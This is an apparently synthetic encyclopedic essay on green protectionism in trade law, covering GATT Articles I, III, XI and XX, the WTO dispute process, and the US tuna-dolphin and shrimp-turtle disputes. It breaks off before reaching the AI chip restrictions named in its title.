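# Green protectionism: developing countries' resistance to environmental trade measures, and what it suggests for AI chip and model restrictions

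## What the charge of green protectionism says, and the trade rules it is argued under

Green protectionism is the use of an environmental justification for a trade measure that shelters domestic producers. The phrase is usually an accusation, not an agreed finding. A government bans, taxes or sets conditions on an import and gives an environmental reason, and the exporting country replies that the measure mainly helps the importer's own firms. Since about 1990, developing countries have made the accusation most often, usually against the United States or the European Union. They have argued it largely under trade law because the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties, lets member governments bring complaints against one another, and few environmental treaties offer a comparable process.

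The term goes back at least to the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. An International Monetary Fund paper of that period, *Environmental Protectionism, North-South Trade, and the Uruguay Round*, examined product rules and eco-labels, trade measures meant to change behaviour abroad, and the trade clauses of environmental treaties for signs of green protectionism. The worry has resurfaced with new policy ideas. When UN talks took up the "green economy" in May 2010, several countries warned that it should not become a cover for protectionism, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

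Some writers now use "green protectionism" more broadly. Yu (2025), in *Shaping a Proactive Trade, Climate Change and Sustainable Development Agenda*, a paper from the advocacy group Third World Network, applies it to enforcing climate goals through trade. Yu's examples are the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the emissions embedded in certain imports, and the EU's rules on deforestation-free products. This definition doesn't require evidence that any domestic producer gained, so the accusation is harder to check than under the narrower meaning.

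### Four complaints under one name

Yu's paper lists nearly all the complaints that critics include in the charge: rich countries pursue competitiveness under the guise of green standards, impose compliance costs on countries that cannot afford them, decide all this outside multilateral bodies, and avoid liability for their past emissions. These complaints are separate, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

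The complaint that a measure is a pretext is about motive, and the best evidence of motive is the measure's design. Protectionism is more likely if domestic producers don't face the same requirement, if exemptions suit an industry but make no environmental sense, or if the government passed over an option that would have protected the environment equally well and its own firms less. Lobbying by those firms is weaker evidence, because an industry already under strict rules will want imports to meet them too, and an environmental group may want the same. Rich countries also make this complaint. When Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, the European Communities claimed that the ban protected Brazil's own retreading industry, according to *WTO Panel decision in Brazil*, a note from the American Society of International Law.

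In a second group of objections, critics accept that the environmental aim is real but argue that the cost falls on poorer exporters. Assessing this claim requires knowing how compliance costs compare for small and large producers, who stopped exporting, and whether the importing country paid any of the costs. Leonelli (2023), in *Environmental Unilateralism and the Chapeau of Article XX GATT*, notes that developing-country governments often lack the money and technical capacity to help their producers comply. Brazil and Indonesia have objected to the EU's deforestation rules on related grounds, and the most contentious issue is market access for countries where small farms predominate.

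Developing countries also object to being governed from abroad. A unilateral measure is a trade restriction that one country or bloc adopts without a treaty that the affected countries have accepted. It often works by linkage, which makes market access depend on environmental, labour or other non-trade conditions. To judge this objection, one would need to know whether the negotiating record shows that the importer sought an agreement first, and whether the measure requires exporting countries to adopt a particular law or accepts any method that gets the same result. A country also has a better claim to act when the harm reaches its own territory, such as pollution on its coast, than when it disapproves of what happens in another country's forests.

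Finally, the exporter may say that the importing country caused more of the damage. This objection can apply even to a measure that has a sincere aim, is cheap to comply with and was patiently negotiated. The evidence for it comes from cumulative emissions or records of who used up a resource. That evidence is strong for carbon dioxide, which builds up over generations, and much weaker for damage that is recent and local.

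So a measure sincerely meant to protect the environment can still be unfair to foreign producers, while a rule that an industry wrote for its own benefit may cost them very little.

### Measures that depend on how a good was made

Most of the disputes concern process-based measures, restrictions that depend on how a product was made or caught rather than on what it is. A plank from a plantation, for example, may be physically identical to one from forest cleared last year. Trade lawyers call harvesting methods like these "non-product-related" process and production methods because they leave no trace in the finished product.

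Exporters have practical reasons to fear these measures. Customs officers can test a toy for lead, but they can't test a plank to learn the state of the forest it came from, so the exporter has to supply proof in the form of records, audits or maps. This proof costs smallholders more per tonne than it costs large estates. The measures also apply to conduct inside the exporter's own territory, and it is unclear where the principle stops. If emissions can decide market access, wages or working hours could too. Developing countries have rejected import charges of this type at the WTO as protectionist since 1996, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise of Climate Protectionism*.

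Developing countries have lost the argument that environmental trade measures are unlawful in themselves. According to Leonelli, after the rulings on tuna and shrimp the dispute became how far a country may go in using its market as leverage. The measures still start at a disadvantage because of the order in which the rules apply.

### The rules, in the order a panel takes them

The core treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), concluded in 1947 and now part of WTO law. Three of its obligations matter most here (GATT, *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 1986). Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, requires a member that gives an advantage to a product from one country to give it immediately and unconditionally to the "like product" from every other member. Article III, the national treatment rule, forbids taxing or regulating imported goods, once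 they are in the market, less favourably than like domestic goods. Article XI prohibits bans, quotas, restrictive licences and other restrictions on imports and exports, except duties, taxes and charges.

Whether a measure breaches Article I or Article III depends largely on whether the products it treats differently are "like". Panels compare physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and tariff classification. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* argues that, on those criteria, cement from Switzerland and cement from India are like products whatever their emissions. A government that treats them differently because of emissions has therefore probably breached one of the two articles, and needs an exception to justify the measure.

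Article XX supplies the excuses. Two of its ten paragraphs carry most environmental cases:

- Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health".
- Paragraph (g) covers measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources", provided that the country also restricts its own production or consumption.

Neither paragraph mentions the environment by name. Panels have repeatedly read (b) to cover it, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, has made clear that (g) can extend to animals and the atmosphere, as IISD's *Environmental exceptions* explains. "Necessary" is the harder test. The measure must contribute materially to its goal, and no less trade-restrictive alternative that achieves the same level of protection may be reasonably available. The complaining country has to name the alternative. (Security measures have an exception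 of their own, Article XXI.)

A measure that fits one of the paragraphs must still satisfy the opening paragraph of Article XX, known as the chapeau. It forbids applying the measure as a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as "a disguised restriction on international trade". METI, Japan's trade ministry, says the chapeau is meant to stop countries from using environmental and similar aims as pretexts for protectionism. Under the chapeau, panels examine how the country applies the measure, not whether its level of protection is too high. They decide which "conditions" count by reference to the measure's goal. For a rule to protect forests, the relevant conditions are those of the forests, not the poverty of the people who farm beside them.

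### An invented ban

Suppose Norland, a rich country, shares a gulf with two poorer leather exporters, Kesh and Tavo. Chromium from tanneries is killing the fish. Norland has long required its own tanneries to install a particular chromium recovery unit, and it now bans leather from any country whose law does not require the same unit. Norland gives Tavo, with which it has a trade agreement, three years to comply and sends a team of engineers to help. It gives Kesh four months, and Kesh brings a complaint.

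The panel can settle the first steps quickly. The ban breaches Article XI because it is a restriction other than a duty. The longer deadline also breaches Article I because it is an advantage given to Tavo's leather but not to like leather from Kesh. Article III would apply if Norland let the leather in and then stopped shops from selling it.

Norland then defends the ban under Article XX, where it needs to satisfy only one of the listed paragraphs. It satisfies paragraph (g) because fish stocks are exhaustible, the ban relates to conserving them, and Norland's own tanneries bear the same burden. Its case under paragraph (b) is weaker because Kesh proposes a limit on chromium measured at the outlet pipe, which would protect the fish equally well and restrict trade less.

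Norland's measure fails under the chapeau. Kesh and Tavo drain into the same gulf, so the relevant conditions are the same, and protecting fish does not explain why one got three years to comply and the other four months. Norland also rejects leather from a Keshi tannery that releases no chromium, only because Keshi law does not require the approved unit.

Norland can repair both faults and keep the ban by giving Kesh the same deadline and help, and by accepting any method that keeps chromium out of the water. Kesh's backyard tanneries, which cannot afford any treatment, would still be shut out. The ruling therefore deals with discrimination and part of the complaint about imposed policy, but it makes no finding on Norland's motives and does little for the smallest producers.

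The palm oil disputes followed this path in practice. The panels accepted the EU's environmental aims under both paragraphs but faulted the way the EU had designed and run its criteria. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, counts only two successes, for American measures on shrimp and tuna, in 48 attempts to use the general exceptions during the WTO's first 26 years. The count is weaker evidence about environmental policy than it appears, because it covers exceptions for every purpose and because a government that loses on the chapeau may be able, like Norland, to keep the measure after correcting it.

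Kesh could also invoke the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), which governs mandatory technical regulations, voluntary standards and many labels. Its definition of a technical regulation covers product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods", and lawyers dispute whether "related" takes in methods that leave no trace in the product. If the agreement applies, two tests matter:

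- Article 2.1 requires treatment no less favourable than that of like domestic products and like products from other countries. The TBT Agreement has no general list of exceptions like Article XX, so the Appellate Body has read this article to permit harm to imports that stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction, applied even-handedly.
- Article 2.2 forbids regulations "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective", taking account of the risks if the objective goes unmet. Environmental protection and national security are both on its open-ended list of objectives.

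Two lesser provisions would also help Kesh. Regulations should, where appropriate, specify performance rather than design, and importing countries must normally give producers, particularly those in developing countries, reasonable time to adapt.

### What poorer countries are owed

Trade law gives poorer members longer deadlines, lighter obligations and technical help under a principle called special and differential treatment. Article 12 of the TBT Agreement, a typical example, requires members to "take account of" developing countries' needs when they write regulations and to provide technical assistance. It also allows time-limited exceptions, but only from a developing country's own duties under the agreement, so its exporters must still meet a rich country's standard.

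Under the environmental law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states must act on global environmental problems, but richer ones have greater obligations. A country may claim special treatment in trade because it is poor; in climate talks it can also argue that others did most of the damage. The complaint about historical responsibility therefore fits naturally in environmental treaties but has almost no place in the GATT. A WTO panel may use other international law to help interpret a WTO agreement, but it rules only on breaches of WTO agreements.

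Scholars disagree about whether that gap needs filling. Leonelli finds that the chapeau permits, but does not require, special treatment for countries in a different social or economic position. Leonelli approves of this because exemptions would weaken the measures while the climate deteriorates, and would rather keep the standards strict and spend far more on helping exporters meet them. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* considers CBAM broadly compatible with WTO law but faults it under climate law for giving the least developed countries no separate treatment. Both accept that a measure can comply with trade law and still leave the poorest exporters with a fair grievance, but they differ on whether the remedy is exemptions or money.

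### How a dispute runs, and where it can now stop

A complaint begins with consultations between the governments, which last up to 60 days. If they fail, the complainant asks the Dispute Settlement Body, made up of all WTO members, for a panel, usually of three experts. The other side can block the first request but not the second. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American duties on 24 November 2026. The panel should report within about six months, and members then adopt its report automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Either side may appeal on points of law before adoption. The WTO's *A unique contribution*, an official guide from before the present crisis, puts the process at about a year, or 15 months with an appeal. Disputes can take far longer. Indonesia requested consultations on palm oil in December 2019, and the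 panel report is dated January 2025.

A government that loses a dispute gets a reasonable period to comply. If it does not, it must negotiate compensation, and if that fails, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, normally by restricting imports up to the value of the trade affected. Retaliation is of little use to a small economy, because it raises prices at home and may barely affect the larger country.

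Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the three members it needs to hear a case, because the United States has blocked every appointment. The United States objects, among other things, that the body missed its 90-day deadline and treated its own reports as precedent. At the November 2026 meeting 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending. The ruling therefore never becomes binding, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. This is known as an appeal into the void. *Into the Void* (Naidu 2026) recounts that the United States made one in February 2026, after a panel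 ruled against the domestic content bonuses in its clean energy subsidy law, the Inflation Reduction Act. By April 2025 there had been 32 such appeals, according to the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*.

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a workaround, promising to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. Cambodia's accession in September 2026 brought it to 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU, China, Brazil and Mexico belong, but the United States does not. A Brazilian complaint against the EU can therefore still end in a binding ruling, but the United States could appeal a ruling against it into the void. Other pairs of countries make their own arrangements, as Indonesia and the EU did in June 2026 when they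 provided for appeal arbitration in any further compliance proceedings in the palm oil case. Some members have also passed laws that let them impose sanctions after an appeal into the void, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Panels still hear cases and follow the Appellate Body's earlier reasoning, so the tests above still determine which side a panel rules for. Reform talks have moved little. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a running account by two long-time observers of the WTO, reported in September that positions had converged only on better access to the system for developing countries, and that differences remained even there. In October members discussed making panel reports final. This would abolish appeals, so a losing government could no longer block a report by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

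## Mexico and the US tuna embargo

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim beneath schools of dolphins. In the 1950s fishermen noticed that they could find the tuna by looking for the dolphins, and many dolphins died in their nets. In November 1990 Mexico began a GATT complaint over whether the United States could refuse Mexican tuna because of these deaths.

Around 1960 the fleet switched from hooks to purse seines, nets up to two kilometres long that the crew draws shut at the bottom. Speedboats chase a school of dolphins and herd it into the net, and the tuna stay with them. Letting the dolphins out while keeping the tuna is difficult because the animals are about the same size. Many dolphins tangled in the mesh and drowned, sometimes hundreds in a single cast of the net. Fishermen themselves found the main remedy, a manoeuvre called backdown, in which the ship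 reverses, the far edge of the net dips below the surface and the dolphins spill out over it. By 1975 about 95% of encircled dolphins escaped through backdown and crews freed another 3%, according to *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021). But the remaining 2% was still a very large number of dolphins, because a single school can hold hundreds or thousands and the boats cast their nets thousands of times a year.

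Ballance and colleagues estimate that dolphin deaths peaked at about 550,000 in 1961, though nobody knows the early figures precisely. Deaths fell to about 20,000 a year by 1980, then rose again. The later figures below come from the *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025) by the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages the fishery. Figures for 2025 come from its *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026).

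| Year | Dolphins killed, all countries' boats | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 132,169 | Highest total since the series began in 1979 |
| 1989 | 98,451 | Last full year before the first embargo |
| 1991 | 27,127 | Embargo on Mexico takes effect |
| 1993 | 3,601 | First full year after the La Jolla Agreement |
| 1999 | 1,348 | Binding regional agreement enters into force |
| 2025 | 942 | Latest full year |

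The totals up to 1992 are estimates from a sample of trips. Since then they have mostly been counts by observers on board.

### How the embargo came about

Public anger over dolphin deaths helped produce the US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, which set the goal of bringing deaths in commercial fishing close to zero. Stricter rules in 1981 led many American boats to take foreign flags or fish elsewhere. Congress worried that foreign boats would cancel out the American gains, so in 1984 it required imported tuna to come from fleets with a dolphin death rate comparable to the American fleet's. It tightened this requirement in 1988.

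The courts ordered the embargo after conservation groups, including Earth Island Institute, sued the government for failing to enforce the law. GATT's *United States* (1991), the report of the panel that heard Mexico's complaint, describes what followed. A court-ordered embargo began on 28 August 1990, and ten days later the government lifted it for Mexico after finding that the Mexican fleet met the standard. In October the court ordered a new embargo because Mexico had not shown that it met a separate limit on one type of dolphin. After an appeal, that embargo took effect on 22 February 1991.

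In March, another court order extended the ban to Venezuela and Vanuatu. From May, importers of tuna from Costa Rica, France, Italy, Japan and Panama had to declare that none of it came from Mexican boats using purse seines in the region. This secondary embargo was meant to stop Mexican tuna from reaching the United States through other countries.

### The 1.25 rule

To export, a country had to show that its regulations were comparable to the American ones and that its fleet's kill rate passed this test:

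*foreign kills per set ≤ 1.25 × US kills per set in the same period*

By Mexico's account, the US rate used for comparison with its fleet in 1989 was 2.9 dolphins killed per set, so the ceiling was about 3.62. Suppose Mexican boats had made 1,000 sets that year and killed 3,400 dolphins. At 3.4 per set, Mexico would have complied. If the American boats had averaged 2.6 instead, the ceiling would have been 3.25, and Mexico would have failed with the same record. Mexico could not know whether it was complying while its boats were fishing, because the US average could not be calculated until the season closed.

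The ceiling was even harder to predict because US officials adjusted the American average to match the types of dolphin and fishing grounds of each foreign fleet. For 1987 the adjusted American average ranged from 2.31 for Panama's fleet to 45.38 for Ecuador's. Mexico also said that only four American vessels still fished in the region, so a few good or bad trips could move the average. The United States admitted that it had not decided how to apply the law if no American boat set nets on dolphins.

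American boats knew their limit in advance: 20,500 dolphins a year for the whole fleet. The United States replied that foreign fleets had no such cap and were allowed a 25% margin, and that the adjustment had raised the foreign ceiling in 16 of 20 comparisons between 1986 and 1989. This reasonably answers the complaint that the rule was too strict, but it doesn't help a government find out partway through the year whether its boats are complying.

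The October embargo rested on a separate limit, under which eastern spinner dolphins could make up no more than 15% of a foreign fleet's kills. A fleet could exceed this limit even after killing fewer eastern spinners and fewer dolphins overall. A fleet that killed 1,000 dolphins, including 140 eastern spinners, would pass at 14%. If it killed 800 the next year, including 130 eastern spinners, it would fail at 16.25%. The American fleet instead had a fixed quota of 2,750 spinners. Mexico pointed out that this equalled 21.75% of all the dolphins American boats killed in 1989, but comparing a quota with actual deaths makes Mexico's case look stronger than it was. The quota was about 13% of the full US allowance.

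### What the two GATT panels decided

The United States argued that it was only applying its own fishing rules at the border, as Article III allows. The panel disagreed in 1991, holding that Article III covers only rules on products as such and that rules about dolphins "could not possibly affect tuna as a product". The United States had to treat Mexican tuna as well as American tuna, however many dolphins were killed catching it. The embargo therefore fell outside Article III and was an import ban, which Article XI forbids. On this reasoning, almost any import ban based on how a product was made would breach the GATT, even if it treated foreign and domestic producers identically.

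The United States also invoked the exceptions in Article XX, arguing that dolphins roam the high seas and belong to no one, so it could act to protect them. Mexico replied that a country may use Article XX only for animals and resources within its own territory. The text does not settle the point, so the panel looked at the drafting history and at the consequences. The drafters of paragraph (b) had been thinking of sanitary rules inside the importing country. The panel reasoned that if each country could also protect animals elsewhere, it could dictate policies that others would have to follow to keep their trade rights, and the GATT would then offer security only to countries with identical regulations. The panel applied the same argument to paragraph (g).

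The panel added that the embargo would have failed even without the territorial limit, because the United States had not shown that it had exhausted the alternatives, in particular an international agreement. It also found that a restriction that depended on an unknowable American average could be neither necessary to protect dolphins nor "primarily aimed at" conserving them. A better-designed law could have met these narrower objections.

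The panel did not find that the United States had acted to protect its fishing industry. It said that the fixed American limit and the retroactive foreign one "could give rise to legitimate concern", but made no finding on them because it had already decided the case. It upheld the voluntary "dolphin safe" label because unlabelled tuna could still be sold and any advantage from the label came from shoppers' choices. The panel suggested that governments wanting trade measures based on differences in environmental policy should amend the GATT or grant a waiver, so that they could set limits to prevent abuse.

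The ruling never became binding. Under the old GATT system, member governments had to adopt a report by consensus, so the United States could have blocked it. Mexico did not press for adoption. Commentators usually explain this by pointing to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Mexico was negotiating with the United States and Canada and which would need votes in a Congress where environmental groups had influence. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is largely the timing.

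The European Economic Community then brought its own complaint, mainly against the secondary embargo. In 1994, the second panel dropped the territorial limit, finding that nothing in Article XX confined its exceptions to resources inside the importing country. The panel still ruled against the United States because the embargoes could save dolphins only if other governments changed their policies. It held that measures designed to force such changes did not qualify for the exceptions. Governments did not adopt this report either.

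### The regional agreements

Meanwhile the fishing countries negotiated, as the first panel had recommended. They concluded the La Jolla Agreement in 1992, the same year that Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration called on governments to avoid unilateral measures like the US embargo. The agreement gave each vessel its own annual limit on dolphin deaths. A captain who reached the limit had to stop setting nets on dolphins for the rest of the year, so each crew bore the consequences of its own carelessness. The countries also agreed to put more observers on board and to let a panel that included industry and environmental groups review suspected violations, though each vessel's own government remained responsible for punishment.

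Dolphin deaths fell from 15,539 in 1992 to 3,601 in 1993. Ballance and colleagues consider the vessel limits remarkably successful, but they also write that the agreements were based on the wish to regain access to the American market. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the embargo. Deaths had already dropped by 45% in 1990, before the lasting embargo on Mexico took effect. By then, however, Mexico faced the threat of an embargo under the 1988 law, and the three largest American canners had announced in April 1990 that they would stop buying tuna caught with dolphins.

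In the Panama Declaration of 1995, twelve governments, including the United States, said they would make the limits on dolphin deaths binding. In return, some of them expected Congress to end the embargoes and redefine "dolphin safe" to cover any set in which observers saw no dolphin die. The binding treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, followed in 1998 and requires an observer on every large purse-seine vessel. In 2024 the limit for the whole fleet was 5,000 deaths, the average vessel's limit was 41, and no vessel exceeded its own, according to the IATTC.

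Mexico got only the first half of what it wanted. In 2000, the United States reopened its market to Mexican tuna caught under the agreement, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) has renewed its approval of Mexico and six other countries until March 2027.

### The fight over the label

The 1990 US law that created the dolphin-safe label denies it to tuna from the region if the boat set a net on dolphins at any time during the trip, even if every dolphin escaped. In 1997 Congress agreed to relax the definition, but only if research found that chasing and encircling dolphins was not significantly harming their populations. The Secretary of Commerce made that finding on 31 December 2002, and environmental groups challenged it the same day. In 2004 a federal court ordered that the old definition stay in place, because the Secretary had repeatedly disregarded Congress's intent. Other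 governments in the regional agreement felt the United States had broken an international commitment.

Mexican tuna could therefore enter the United States but was hard to sell there, because the big canners and retailers wanted the label. In October 2008 Mexico filed a WTO complaint, known as US–Tuna II (DS381).

In 2012 the Appellate Body departed from the 1991 panel's view that the label was voluntary. Nobody had to use the label, but no other claim about dolphin safety was allowed on a can sold in the United States, so the Appellate Body treated the rules as a mandatory technical regulation under the TBT Agreement. It found that they broke Article 2.1 because they were not even-handed. Tuna from the eastern tropical Pacific had to meet strict conditions, while tuna caught in other oceans, where other fishing methods also kill dolphins, could carry the label without comparable proof that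 none had died. Mexico lost its other main argument, that the label was more trade-restrictive than necessary under Article 2.2. The United States could therefore keep its ban on labelling tuna caught by encirclement as dolphin-safe if it dealt properly with the risks elsewhere.

In 2013 the United States began to require assurances that boats in other regions had not killed or seriously injured dolphins. WTO rulings in 2015 found that the rules still discriminated. The United States tightened them again in 2016, adding training for captains and more paperwork. In April 2017 WTO arbitrators still allowed Mexico to retaliate by up to $163 million a year, because they measured the harm done by the 2013 rules. A compliance panel then approved the 2016 rules, and the Appellate Body agreed in December 2018 that the conditions were calibrated to the risk that each fishing method posed in each part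 of the ocean. According to the WTO's *United States* (2019), WTO members adopted that ruling on 11 January 2019. The adoption left Mexico with no basis for retaliating.

So in a decade of litigation Mexico obtained stricter rules for its competitors and no label for its own main fishing method.

### Was it protectionism?

The evidence that the embargo was a pretext is thin. Conservation groups forced it on a government that had tried to let Mexican tuna in, and American boats worked under real restrictions. Mexico argued that Congress tightened the import rules only after the American fleet had moved away, which would be better evidence of a pretext, but the United States answered that most of the boats left after the 1988 amendments. The complaint that the United States imposed its policy on Mexico is much stronger. The United States judged Mexico by a changing standard that it did not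 apply to its own boats, and it had not exhausted the option of a treaty.

Mexico could also point to the fishery's history. American boats developed the method and dominated the fishery in the 1970s, when more than 350,000 dolphins died in a year, according to the US government fact sheet *Historical Events in Reducing Dolphin Mortality*.

The label is harder to judge. Until 2016 the charge of protectionism had some merit, because the looser rules for other oceans favoured competing fleets, including American boats that had moved to the western Pacific. The rules also ignored how much the fishery had changed. In 2025 boats killed 942 dolphins in 11,175 sets, or 0.08 per set. The ceiling for Mexico in 1989 was more than 40 times that rate. The 2025 figures cover every country's boats, and Mexico's made about a fifth of the large-vessel trips in 2024. Observers recorded no deaths in 96.1%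 of sets that year. In 2017 the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, approved an alliance of companies that make up over 90% of Mexico's yellowfin and skipjack tuna industry.

A Mexican boat that releases every dolphin alive, with an observer watching, can still fail to qualify for the American label. It can use the regional agreement's dolphin-safe label, but the US does not allow that label in its market. The regional label covers only tuna from sets in which observers saw no dolphin killed or seriously injured. Earth Island Institute objects that the agreement permits up to 5,000 dolphin deaths a year and calls this dolphin safe, but this confuses the label's standard with a separate limit on deaths across the whole fleet.

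The better defence of the American label is that the chase itself does harm. Ballance and colleagues report that around 1998 to 2000 boats chased the average northeastern offshore spotted dolphin 10.6 times a year and netted it 3.2 times. Scientists found that a smaller share of females were pregnant where fishing had been heavier. In data from 1973 to 1990, between 75% and 95% of the nursing mothers that died in nets had no calf with them, which suggests that calves lose their mothers during the chase and may die unseen. If those calves all died, calf deaths were about 14% higher than recorded. But these are correlations, and the figures on missing calves come from mothers that died, so they are weak evidence of how often mothers that crews release have lost their calves.

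The dolphins' slow recovery also suggests that the chase harms them. By 1993 scientists estimated that the northeastern offshore spotted dolphin was down to 19% of its numbers before the fishery, and the eastern spinner to 44%. With so few deaths in the nets, US scientists expected both to grow by about 4% a year. Surveys up to 2000 suggested growth of 1.7% for the spotted dolphin and 1.4% for the spinner, too little to distinguish from no growth. The tuna commission (IATTC) disputes that the chase is the cause. In *Updated information on the status of the dolphin stocks in the EPO*, it argues that hidden deaths would have to be more than 20 times the observed ones, which it considers highly unlikely. Surveys in 2003 and 2006 gave higher numbers, but with wide margins of error, and there has been no full survey since.

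Researchers funded by the tuna industry have used drones to film 70 sets by Mexican and Panamanian boats, and followed calves in 66 of them. According to IATTC's *Dolphin research projects* (2025), the commission's staff were still reviewing the report on the Mexican voyages in October 2025. If mothers and calves nearly always stay together, there is little reason to deny the label to a set in which no dolphin died. If they often separate and the calves die, calling the tuna dolphin safe would mislead shoppers, and Mexico's low death count would leave out part of the harm.

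## The US shrimp import ban and its Asian challengers

Earth Island Institute, one of the groups whose lawsuit led to the tuna embargo, also sued over shrimp. Shrimp trawlers catch sea turtles in their nets, and the turtles drown if the nets stay underwater too long. A 1989 US law bans imports of shrimp caught in ways that may harm turtles, unless the exporting country protects them about as well as the United States does. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996 and won in 1998. The ban is still in force, and the case is the main source of guidance on when a country may restrict imports because of harm abroad.

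### Turtle excluder devices and Section 609

A turtle excluder device (TED) is a grid with a trapdoor, fitted inside a trawl net. Shrimp pass between the bars to the back of the net, while turtles are too big and leave through the trapdoor. Earthjustice's *World Trade Organization Rules Against U.S. Sea Turtle Protection Law*, a statement from an American environmental law group, puts the cost at $50 to $400 a net. It also quotes a campaigner's estimate that TEDs cut turtle deaths from shrimp fishing by up to 97%. That is an upper figure from an interested party, but the scientists who advised the WTO panel generally agreed that TEDs work if crews install them properly and adapt them to local waters.

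The National Marine Fisheries Service developed the device and in 1983 began giving it to volunteers. Too few fishermen used it regularly, so in 1987 the government issued rules requiring it on larger offshore trawlers in the areas where most turtles were dying. Smaller boats could instead limit each tow to 90 minutes. The rules took full effect in 1990, and the government later extended them to nearly all waters where trawlers were likely to meet turtles.

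Congress applied the policy to imports in November 1989, through Section 609 of Public Law 101-162. The law told the State Department to seek agreements with other countries to protect sea turtles and, from May 1991, banned imports of shrimp caught with gear harmful to them. To avoid the ban, a country had to obtain a certificate each year by showing either that its shrimp fishing posed no threat to turtles, for example because its boats worked only in cold water, or that its rules and its rate of accidental turtle capture were comparable to those of the United States. The ban did not cover farmed shrimp.

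At first the State Department applied the law only to 14 countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to fit TEDs across their trawl fleets. Earth Island Institute and five other plaintiffs, including an association of Georgia fishermen, argued that the law had no geographical limit. In *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1995), Judge Aquilino of the US Court of International Trade agreed, and on 29 December ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996.

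The government asked the court for another year. It argued that the May deadline "will achieve no conservation benefit", because fishermen need training and practice before TEDs save any turtles, and that countries forced to hurry might give up. The court refused. In October 1996 it also ruled that the law banned all shrimp from uncertified countries, even shrimp caught with a TED. An appeals court set that ruling aside in June 1998, but in practice the United States kept such shrimp out for as long as the WTO case lasted.

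### The complaint

The four countries began their complaint on 8 October 1996. Thailand had already started to require TEDs, and it received its certificate a month later. It stayed in the case because the United States could withdraw the certificate at any time.

The complainants argued that they already protected turtles and that the United States had no right to tell them how. The GATT panel's report of May 1998 records what each country said it was doing:

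- India had protected turtles by law since 1972. About 600,000 olive ridley turtles nested each year around Gahirmatha, on the Orissa coast, where the local government banned fishing within 20 kilometres.
- Malaysia had protected all turtle eggs on the Turtle Islands of Sabah for more than two decades. Average annual nestings there rose from 2,633 in 1982–86 to 8,084 in 1990–94.
- Pakistan had protected more than 1.5 million eggs since 1979. It also said that its fishermen caught shrimp only by hand-hauled methods, which should have earned it an exemption.
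- Thailand banned trawling within three kilometres of the shore, where it said its turtles lived. It reported that surveys between 1967 and 1996 had found no turtles killed in shrimp nets.

The United States replied that saving eggs does little good if trawlers drown the adults. Scientists estimated that it takes 1,000 to 10,000 eggs to produce one adult female. A Malaysian hatchery programme that incubated about 33,000 eggs a year would therefore have added 3 to 33 adult females annually, and trawlers could offset that by drowning a few dozen. Nesting leatherbacks in Terengganu, on Malaysia's east coast, had declined by 95% since 1956.

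This argument is good for some species and weaker for others. Michael Guinea, one of five scientists who advised the WTO panel, said that trawling generally put olive ridleys and loggerheads at risk but left most green turtles, and usually hawksbills and leatherbacks, relatively unaffected. If he is right, TEDs would matter a good deal for the olive ridleys off India but much less for the green turtles of Sabah and Sarawak, the two states that supplied over 90% of Malaysia's shrimp exports to the United States. Nesting in Sabah rose without TEDs, which fits this view.

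The two sides also disagreed about the commercial damage. Malaysia's shrimp exports to the United States fell from $9.1 million in 1995 to $4.9 million in 1996. India reported that sales in one major category dropped from $10.9 million in October 1996, when enforcement against it began, to $6.8 million in November. One month's fall is weak evidence, and the United States answered that its total shrimp imports from India between May and December were 27% higher than a year earlier. Farmed shrimp helps to explain the difference, because India sent more of it to the United States and sold its trawled shrimp elsewhere. Guinea concluded that the ban had rearranged the trade without saving turtles, since the trawlers fished as much as before.

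### What the Appellate Body decided

The panel ruled for the exporters. It reasoned that if one member could make market access depend on exporters' policies, others could do the same with conflicting demands, and the trading system would break down. It therefore held that all measures of this type fell outside Article XX, a conclusion close to that of the second tuna panel. The United States appealed, though it did not dispute that the ban breached Article XI.

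In October 1998, the Appellate Body rejected the panel's reasoning. Many of the measures that Article XX of the GATT excuses require exporters to follow a policy chosen by the importer, so the panel's reading would have left most of the exceptions useless. The Appellate Body also faulted the panel for starting with the chapeau, because a panel must identify an exception before it can judge whether a country has abused it. The Appellate Body therefore began its own analysis with paragraph (g). It also decided that panels may accept briefs from campaign groups.

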